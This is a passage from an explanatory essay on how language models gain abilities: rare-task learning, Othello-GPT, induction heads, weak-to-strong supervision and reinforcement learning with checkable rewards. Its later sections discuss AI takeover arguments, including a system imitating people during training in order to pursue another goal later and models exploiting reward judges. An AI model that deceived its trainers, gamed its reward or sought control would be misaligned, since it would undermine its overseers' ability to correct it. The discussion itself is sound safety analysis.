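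Larger networks have more capacity, and they also forget less. In a small network, updates from common tasks overwrite what the network learned from a rare task before that task appears again. A larger network has already removed most of its error on the common tasks, so they produce only weak updates and progress on the rare task can accumulate. In the simplified experiment, training the small networks up to ten times longer brought no improvement.

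Huang and colleagues then trained real language models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into this text: comparing two tokens according to a hidden ordering, and modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The examples ranged in frequency from about 1,000 per batch of training data to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. These models also did well on examples that the team had kept out of training, so they had not just memorised the answers. A model learned the comparison task less well from 100 examples every 100 batches than from one example in every batch, although the total was the same.

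The largest of these models is small by current standards. Huang and colleagues say their account complements other explanations, such as that larger networks can represent a wider range of functions.

Naturally occurring abilities also seem to arrive in a fairly regular order. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 91 small tasks on copies of models saved at different stages of training. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They first reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. They learned copying first, then simple operations on strings of letters and picking facts out of a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, and then multistep arithmetic. Tasks that combined several skills usually came after the skills they required.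 However, the order was consistent only when the team used a fixed level of accuracy, not when it measured each task against the model's own best score.

Frequency does not completely determine the order in which a network learns skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the parameters. It reports that a network trained with an optimizer called Lion failed to learn some frequent skills while learning some less frequent ones.

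Developers can use these results to teach a chosen task. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding more examples of the task may be cheaper than building a larger model. But a developer who builds a larger model for other reasons will also get abilities from the rare parts of the data, and nobody has a full list of what those parts contain. They include descriptions of how to find flaws in software, which are much rarer than small talk.

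### What Othello-GPT learned about the board

A model with a low loss might have stored many correlations between words without learning what produced the text, and those correlations could fail in unfamiliar cases. Checking whether a model has learned what produced its data is easier with a board game than with language, because nobody can write down everything that determines what people say.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Each game was written as a list of squares such as "E3", and the model's only task was to predict the next move. It was given no rules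 and no picture of the board.

On games outside its training set, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. Before training, its error rate was 93.29%. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy without any games that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

The team then looked for the board inside the network using *probes*, small separate classifiers that took the network's internal activity as input and predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only weigh and add up the activity, was wrong at least 20% of the time. A slightly more complex probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. A complex probe could in principle compute the board from the list of moves, but the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on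 an untrained network, so most of the information must have come from training.

A network could contain information about the board without using it. To test whether this network used it, Li and colleagues altered the internal activity in the middle of a prediction until the probe's output changed for one square. If the network was using this representation, its predictions should then match the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. Compared with the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These impossible boards are especially good evidence because they could not have been in the training data.

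*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found linear representations of the board in the same trained network that Li and colleagues had studied, though they had thought the representation was essentially nonlinear. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game. They report up to 99% accuracy at matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and the features were similar across models.

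However, Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the board, and the board determines which moves are legal. Ordinary text describes only part of the world that produced it, and often wrongly. The amount of data also seems to matter, since the model's error rate rose to 5.17% when Li and colleagues trained it on about 110,000 championship games instead of 20 million random ones. They left open whether similar results would hold for natural language. Their experiment refutes the claim that predicting a sequence can teach only surface patterns, but it does not show how accurately a chatbot represents the world.

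### Learning a task from the prompt

A model learns addition and the Othello board during training, but *in-context learning* lets it pick up new associations afterwards. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, define this as acquiring and applying new associations from the input alone, without changing the model's parameters. For instance, a user might show a model five film reviews, with the positive ones marked "blue" and the negative ones "green", and then give it a sixth. The model can label the sixth by the same rule, although no training text used those words that way.

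This ability became well known in 2020 through GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in the paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Like GPT-2, GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token. The examples in the prompt serve as labels, but only for that prompt.

Researchers understand one simple form of in-context learning in detail. It relies on attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a text that mentions Michael Jordan and later repeats the name "Michael". Two heads in different layers work together to complete it:

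1. A head in an earlier layer records, at each position, which token came just before. The position of "Jordan" now carries the information that "Michael" preceded it.
2. When "Michael" appears again, a head in a later layer searches for a position that carries this information. It finds "Jordan" and raises the probability that "Jordan" comes next.

The second is called an *induction head*. It works equally well for a name invented a paragraph earlier, because it stores no facts about Michael Jordan.

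Training would produce such a mechanism because it reduces the loss. If ten surnames are equally likely after "Michael", the loss is log 10, or 2.3 nats, and finding the surname earlier in the text can remove nearly all of it. Repeated names and phrases occur in almost every document, unlike sums. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that copying is the first skill to appear.

Experiments support this account in small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that disabling induction heads damaged in-context learning, and that the heads form abruptly during training, just as in-context learning sharply improves. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on somewhat larger models that had to learn patterns in artificial sequences. After the researchers disabled all the induction heads, models with 0.5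 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters still beat chance, but much less clearly than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

Muşat and colleagues also explain how the mechanism forms. They proved that, in a minimal version of the task, training moves the parameters through only 19 dimensions of the space of possible settings. In their experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

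Larger models seem to use more complicated versions of the same idea, but the evidence about them comes mostly from their behaviour. Completing a repeated name is also much simpler than learning an invented grading scheme. Even so, in-context learning is the clearest example so far of an ability that a list of trained tasks can't fully describe, because users can define new tasks after training has finished.

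### Combining skills in new ways

Arora and Goyal use combinations of skills to give a mathematical reason to doubt that everything a language model does was already somewhere in its training text. Some critics hold that view, and the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called such systems "stochastic parrots".

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* assumes that language draws on a large set of basic skills, such as resolving pronouns or understanding causes, and that each passage requires k of these skills, drawn at random. It also assumes that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands the passage, and that the model's loss on these questions closely follows its avoidable loss at predicting text. Finally, it assumes that avoidable loss falls with scale as the Chinchilla formula describes, and doesn't try to explain how gradient descent achieves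 this.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on a small share of passages. Because each passage requires a random set of skills, Arora and Goyal can prove a limit on how many skills have an error rate far above the average, whichever passages the model fails on.

The proof also extends to combinations of skills. If the passages are joined in pairs, each double passage has twice the loss of a single one, so a model with half the original loss will do as well on double passages as the original model did on single ones. A double passage requires 2k random skills, which is the same as k random pairs of skills. The proof therefore guarantees that the new model is at least as competent with pairs of skills as the original model was guaranteed to be with single skills.

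Under the Chinchilla formula, ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data cut the avoidable loss roughly in half. One such step takes a model from single skills to pairs, and another takes it to sets of four. Each step requires about a hundred times as much computing, because the computing needed for training grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data.

Most of these combinations cannot have been in the training data. With 10,000 skills, there are about 417 trillion possible sets of four. A training set of 1.4 trillion tokens contains 2.8 billion passages of 500 tokens. If each passage uses eight skills, it contains 70 sets of four, so the whole training set covers at most 0.05% of the possible sets. A model that was competent at even a tenth of the possible sets would have learned to combine skills that never appeared together in its training data.

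Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Skill-Mix* by repeatedly picking k skills at random from a list and asking a model to write a text that used all of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at a time. Their probability calculations suggest that it was combining skills in ways that had not occurred in its training.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that skills mix at random. If they do, the combinations missing from the training text are absent only by chance and resemble the ones that are there. In real text, many combinations are missing because few people have both skills or because nobody has needed them together. Arora and Goyal say that their definition of competence does not cover kinds of text that were not in training. They also cannot predict how quickly a model improves within a specialised field. *Skill-Mix* does better here because it picks combinations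 regardless of whether anyone would normally use them. However, writing a passage that shows five skills is much easier than using five skills to carry out a plan.

### How the objective affects accuracy

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that language models' accuracy would depend on how likely the correct answer was as a piece of text, because these models developed by predicting internet text. Accuracy shouldn't depend on this if a model has learned a general procedure. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve. One task used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Internet forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers.

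| Task for GPT-4 | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% (answer is a natural sentence) | 13% (answer is an unlikely string of words) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (answer is a natural sentence) | 53% (answer is an unlikely string of words) |
| Encode in rot-13 | 21% (input is a natural sentence) | 11% (input is an unlikely string of words) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (most common version of the rules) | 23% (rare version) |

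The task's frequency also mattered. Both models were much better at decoding a shift of 13 (rot-13) than a shift of 2. A shift of 2 is no harder to decode, but rot-13 is about 60 times as common in internet text.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one output fits a cipher's input, so a model that had learned the cipher perfectly would need only the first factor to find the answer. If the model has learned it imperfectly, several outputs remain possible, and the second factor favours the one that reads most naturally. In one case, the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

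These results are a serious objection to the idea that once a model acquires a skill, it can use that skill anywhere. But they don't show a fixed limit. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for language models than others. They also used plain prompts, and asking for step-by-step work can raise accuracy considerably.

The same team repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had also trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effect was weaker but remained. Accuracy at decoding rot-13 rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. On the original tasks, o1-preview did about equally well at common and rare versions, partly because it scored nearly perfectly on both. The gap returned when the team made the tasks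 harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Forming acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first barely affected accuracy (99.9% against 100%), but o1-preview used far more reasoning tokens.

No equally direct test of models from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist, so it is uncertain how much of the effect remains. The indirect evidence is mixed. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a cipher with a shift of 12. Its best score was 36% on natural text and 20% on random text, as McCoy and colleagues would expect. By contrast, *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models sometimes did better in less widely used programming languages than in popular ones. But it tested mostly small or older models, and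 a language's popularity is only a rough guide to how much of it was in a model's training data.

More recent work uses rare programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) sets problems in five languages that people invented as curiosities. Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public code repositories as these languages do, so a model cannot solve the problems by recalling familiar code. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes how coding agents, systems that write and run code over many steps, handle such languages through metaprogramming, which means writing programs that produce other programs. For instance, an agent could write a Python program that generates the code it needs in the rare language. That would be consistent with McCoy and colleagues' results, because the agent would still rely on what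 was common in its training. Because the task is rare, the agent would need some extra steps, as o1-preview needed extra tokens, but it could still find the answer.

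## Can a system outperform the people and labels it learned from?

A language model that learns skills from human text might still seem unable to outperform the people who wrote that text, since training teaches it to do what they do. Labels seem to impose a similar limit, because a system trained on labels that contain mistakes should learn to repeat them.

This limit doesn't apply to systems that don't learn from people. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. The rules of chess determine who has won, so the program could score its own games. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that AlphaZero far surpassed earlier champion programs such as Stockfish. But few tasks can be scored so easily and reliably. A learner that has only human examples is a better test of the supposed limit.

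### Chess models that beat the players they copied

Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion human games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained three small language models, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The first model was trained only on games by players rated below 1000, the second below 1300 and the third below 1500. The models received the moves and the result of each game, but no ratings, no picture of the board and no rules. During testing, a model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

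To get a rating, each model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% against them. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

The gain depended on the sampling temperature, τ, a setting that controls how a program chooses among the possible next tokens. The program usually picks each token with a probability proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. At a temperature of 1, it picks each token as often as the model predicts. Close to 0, it almost always picks the most probable one. The chess models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the ratings of about 1500 came at a temperature of 0.001.

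Zhang and colleagues proved why a temperature of 1 is not enough in a simplified setting, where k players contribute equally to the data. A model that learns this data perfectly predicts the average of their behaviour,

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

where f_i(y|x) is the probability that player i chooses move y in position x. The model's expected result is then the average of the players' results, and an average cannot be higher than the best of them. In effect, the model plays like a randomly chosen member of the group.

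Lowering the temperature changes this. Suppose two players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time, but make different mistakes otherwise.

| | Best move | First mistake | Second mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Player B | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Model at temperature 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Model at temperature 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Model at temperature 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

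Each player gets this position wrong more often than right, yet the model gets it right every time at the lowest temperature.

In the real games, most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. According to Stockfish's evaluation, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the weakest model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits how weaker players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

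Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its training games were less varied. They measured how much players' moves varied in positions that had occurred more than 100 times, and found that the variation fell as the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. This explanation agrees with the theory, although three datasets are not much evidence and the measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

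### Voting and shared mistakes

Picking the most probable move works like holding a vote among the players in the training data. Suppose three judges must choose between two answers, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If three judges are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98%. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many there are. And if each judge is independently right only 40% of the time, a majority of three does worse than any of them, at 35.2%.

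When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any other. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can therefore outperform a group of experts who each know one area and guess at random outside it. Suppose there are ten equally common areas, a different expert for each, and four possible answers to every question. Each expert scores 10% + 90% × 25% = 32.5% overall. On any question, one expert knows the answer and the other nine guess, so on average the right answer gets 32.5% of the votes and each wrong answer gets 22.5%. A model that learns these shares and always picks the most popular answer is right every time.

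Real people rarely guess at random outside their field, and they often share the same ignorance. A model trained on the medical writing of 1850 would probably have blamed cholera on bad air. Voting can remove errors that differ from person to person, but it can't produce an answer that nobody gave. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that their results offer no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions beyond a human expert. Even at the lowest temperature, their weakest model had less than a 50% chance of beating the easiest Stockfish level tested.

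In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model might surpass its sources: removing their errors, selecting among their skills, and generalising those skills. They trained models on data from simulated experts with different knowledge, and several kinds of diversity in that data helped the models exceed their sources. Generalising skills is the most relevant to general ability, because it could take a model beyond what any of its sources demonstrated. Arora and Goyal address the same possibility in their work on combining skills.

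### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI, studied this problem by having a weak model teach a strong one. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for a task, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
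2. Train a much stronger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do.

The team measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher)

A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as it would with correct labels scores 1. In one test, the teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student used features from a newer network that had learned from unlabeled photographs. It was right 64.2% of the time after training on AlexNet's answers and 74.9% after training on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, a score of 0.415.

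Burns and colleagues also tested language models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the student typically recovered about 25% of the gap. That share rose to nearly 80% when the team changed the loss to reinforce the student's own confident predictions, even where these contradicted the teacher. On chess puzzles, the smallest teachers were little help to the strongest students, but using a chain of intermediate-sized models, each teaching the next, improved the results.

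Reward models did much worse. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. On this task, the students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is worrying because judging an AI system's replies is much closer to the problem the team set out to study than answering quiz questions is.

The students beat their teachers even though training rewarded them for agreeing. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained in the ordinary way should copy its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. In practice, the students had only limited data, and the larger ones copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than the smaller ones did.

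The kind of mistake also matters, as it does in voting. When the team replaced the teacher's mistakes with random ones, a student could do substantially better than the labels it learned from. They then made the teacher's answers trivially easy to copy by including them in the questions. The average share of the gap that the student recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to about 5% with the modified loss. A system that is very good at predicting what people think might likewise learn its human teachers' mistakes along with their intentions.

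These experiments show that the labels used in the last stage of training don't limit a system that has already learned a great deal, but they don't show a system surpassing everything it learned from. Burns and colleagues describe the teacher as drawing out knowledge the student already has, and some of that knowledge came from human text about the same tasks. They think abilities beyond human level, which no text demonstrates directly, may be harder to draw out.

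*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets mathematical limits on how well the student can do. For the student to succeed, the teacher has to generalise well and have reliable confidence in its answers. Too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student copy the teacher's errors. For tasks that require predicting a distribution, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

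*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a model's success with scarce data or noisy rewards depends largely on what it learned before reinforcement learning. Good results on familiar data may also not carry over when people's preferences change. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines this problem in reward models trained by weaker ones.

### Is predicting people harder than being one?

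Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, gives a different reason to doubt that human text limits a model to human ability. He argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what someone writes can be harder than writing it.

Predicting a text may require an ability that writing it didn't, though this doesn't mean a model will gain that ability. Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their two prime factors, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model that predicts the text from left to right is given 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. For primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it either.

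More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists learn the result of an experiment by running it, but a model predicting their paper has to work out the result beforehand. An author may spend hours on a passage, while a model has a fixed number of computing steps for each token. Human mistakes can be hard to predict too, and a model that predicts them well may not be as prone to making them, just as an actress can convincingly play someone who makes more mistakes than she does if she knows exactly which ones that person would make.

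The next-token loss therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, so imitating human text can in principle produce abilities people lack. This doesn't show that any actual model will acquire them. In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic saw no reason to think that networks of a realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, could ever predict so well. McCoy and colleagues' findings about models' errors on simple ciphers show how far a model can fall short of what its loss rewards.

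Yudkowsky also wrote that the task of these models is "harder than being an actual human". Another commenter objected that the comparison makes little sense, because human brains also make predictions. Perfectly predicting the light that reaches a person's eyes would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet, and people get by without doing either. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only to rebut the claim about imitation, not to compare the two tasks in the abstract. His argument is sound in that limited form.

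A model could also have an ability that never appears in its output. If it perfectly predicts an average chess player's moves, it will blunder as often as that player does, even if it could find better moves. To get better play from it, someone has to lower the sampling temperature or train it further.

### Would a good imitator take over?

This tendency to behave like the people in the data is the basis of a case for safety. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Their simple argument has five steps:

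1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Even among people who did gain it, very few would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well.
5. It is therefore very unlikely to take control and allow extinction.

The first step supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Many people have sought as much power as they could get, but none had the means to control everyone, so history doesn't show what people would do with those means. An accurate imitation of a person would lack them too, but a system can learn from human examples and still surpass its sources. At low temperature, the chess model trained on players rated up to 1000 played much better than any of them, so it would have been easy to tell apart. The gain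 was modest, but it shows that the ordinary settings developers use to get better answers can also make a system a less faithful imitator. A system could also run as a million copies, which no person in history has done.

The second step matters less here, because an AI takeover doesn't have to end in extinction. People who would never let humanity die out might still keep power they had gained.

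Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper answering six arguments that imitators are dangerous. One comes from a January 2023 tweet by Yudkowsky. According to this argument, a system must contain some ability to plan in order to imitate a person who is planning. The argument's conclusion is that this internal planner will probably discover that gaining control over people is the best way to achieve its ends, and then do it.

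Cohen and Hutter make two replies. First, human planning is usually a bit lazy, so the system can predict people without a planner that considers using every available resource. Second, a planner needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of what those actions do, and something else has to carry out the plan it produces. If it works out which emails and bank payments would get computers built, no computers appear until someone sends the emails and makes the payments. The exception would be a planner whose listed actions were to write values into the same computer memory that holds its plan, because producing the plan would then carry it out. But imitating human planning doesn't require such a list.

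The second reply convincingly answers the claim that a planner inside a model is dangerous simply because it exists. The reply is weaker when developers connect the model to email or a bank account, because software then carries out whatever the model writes. Cohen and Hutter could answer that the model would still write only what a person would write, but that depends on how faithfully it imitates people. A system might also imitate people during training in order to pursue another goal later. Cohen and Hutter say they have no knockdown argument against this possibility, partly because their reply depends on how the network is built.

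Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation. They think reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term pose a much greater risk, because developers train them to be as competent as possible, whether or not the result is human-like. AlphaZero did not learn by imitation and, more importantly, the leading chatbots don't learn by imitation alone. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the most advanced language models of the time, including ChatGPT and reasoning models such as o1-preview, as reinforcement learning agents. Only base models and models further trained only on human examples clearly fit the argument about imitation.

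Developers do try to keep reward-trained models close to the base model. They commonly have training maximise

reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the base model, KL measures how far their predictions differ, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away. If β is very large, the result remains almost a pure imitator. If it is small, the reward can pull the model a long way from human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue that this penalty can fail as a safeguard when the base model is itself only a predictor of trusted behaviour.

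The text that models learn to predict is no longer written entirely by humans. A reader of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that, by 2024, what a model could learn from human text alone was only of theoretical interest, because developers were also using synthetic data and human feedback. A model that learns from the output of reward-trained systems is partly imitating those systems, and the fact that no human has taken over the world is weak evidence about what those systems would do.

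## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Developers often train a base model further by rewarding correct answers. Nobody has to show the model how to reach an answer, so this stage could take it beyond anything in its training text, much as self-play took AlphaZero beyond human chess. Or it might only make the model more reliable at things the base model already managed occasionally, in which case training on text would still limit the model's abilities.

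### How training on checkable answers works

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suits problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics and coding exercises. At each step:

1. Using random sampling, the model writes several different solutions to the same problem.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code on test cases. A right solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whatever the reasoning looked like.
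3. Training makes the tokens in right solutions more likely and those in wrong solutions less likely.

Helpful steps appear more often in right solutions than in wrong ones, so training over many problems makes them more likely, even though nothing labels them as helpful.

A widely used version called GRPO gives each solution a weight,

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward for solution i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the solutions to that problem. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its weight is +3.87, so rare successes have a large effect.

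If all 16 solutions are wrong, their rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce at least one right solution in about 15% of groups. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, that falls to about one group in 60,000. Training therefore has to start from solutions the model already produces occasionally, and the dispute is about how far beyond them training can take the model.

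### Reasoning habits in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company started from a base model and gave it no example solutions to imitate. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to judge the output, because models in large-scale training tend to exploit such judges.

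Over 10,400 training steps, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The model's solutions also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its solutions.

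Neither reward specified checking or starting again, so these habits count as unspecified abilities, but they may not have been new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite several studies that trace such habits to base models, and they add an example of their own. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a problem about how many residents of a town own four kinds of object. Its first calculation produced a negative number of people. The model wrote that there must be an error, tried again, reached another contradiction, and then found the right answer with a different approach.

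The researchers picked this solution from 2,048 samples, and Qwen2.5-7B is not the model DeepSeek started from. Still, the example shows that a model can learn from text alone to go back and correct itself. Reinforcement learning may have made an existing habit common in DeepSeek's model instead of creating it.

### How pass@k compares two models

To separate new abilities from more reliable ones, Yue and colleagues measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is right. If each sample is independently right with probability p,

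pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that a model solves in 1% of samples has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. In practice, researchers don't know p. They draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The result is the share of those choices that include a correct solution.

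Training can raise a model's score at one value of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, and lower it at another. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises the first to 60% but drops the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 1% to 30%. With 500 attempts, the base model would probably solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only the first.

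| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| Trained model | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt and far worse with 256.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, using mathematics, coding and problems that included images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each (k = 1), but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

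Longer training made the contrast sharper. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A lucky guess can produce the right final answer to a mathematics problem, so the team also read the reasoning behind rare successes. They found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved in a set of school-level questions. The coding results followed the same trend as the mathematics results, and a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

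Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems they can solve. They suggest that because language allows so many possible outputs, almost any attempt that differs greatly from the base model's usual output is nonsense and earns no reward. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every value of k they tested. So Qwen's size and design did not prevent it from learning more.

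### What the overtaking does and does not show

The results are good evidence that a large gain in ordinary test scores need not mean a model can solve anything new. They are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. In shorter runs with six different algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model at pass@256 on one standard test, though by about one percentage point or less. In a published range of coding problems, the trained model solved one that its base model had missed, but missed four that the base model had solved.

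Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if even one of 256 attempts succeeds. Without a checker, a user can't tell which attempt to trust. Reliability also matters more in long tasks. If a system completes each step of a 20-step task half the time and cannot recover from errors, it finishes about one attempt in a million. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of them. Training that only made existing abilities more reliable could therefore turn a system that almost never completes a plan into one that usually does.

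There is also no sharp boundary around what a base model can do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the boundary as the set of problems a model would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. But language models normally give every possible token some probability, so a base model could eventually produce almost any solution by chance, and training could hardly ever count as adding an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually succeed. They rely instead on 128 to 1,024 attempts being realistic, and their claim is strongest when limited to that range.

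It also offers little support to the bounded-capability argument. A base model's rare successes already depend on abilities that its training never specified. If reinforcement learning only brings these out, the model is still limited to what it happened to learn from prediction, not to a list of tasks that developers chose.

### Longer training and harder problems

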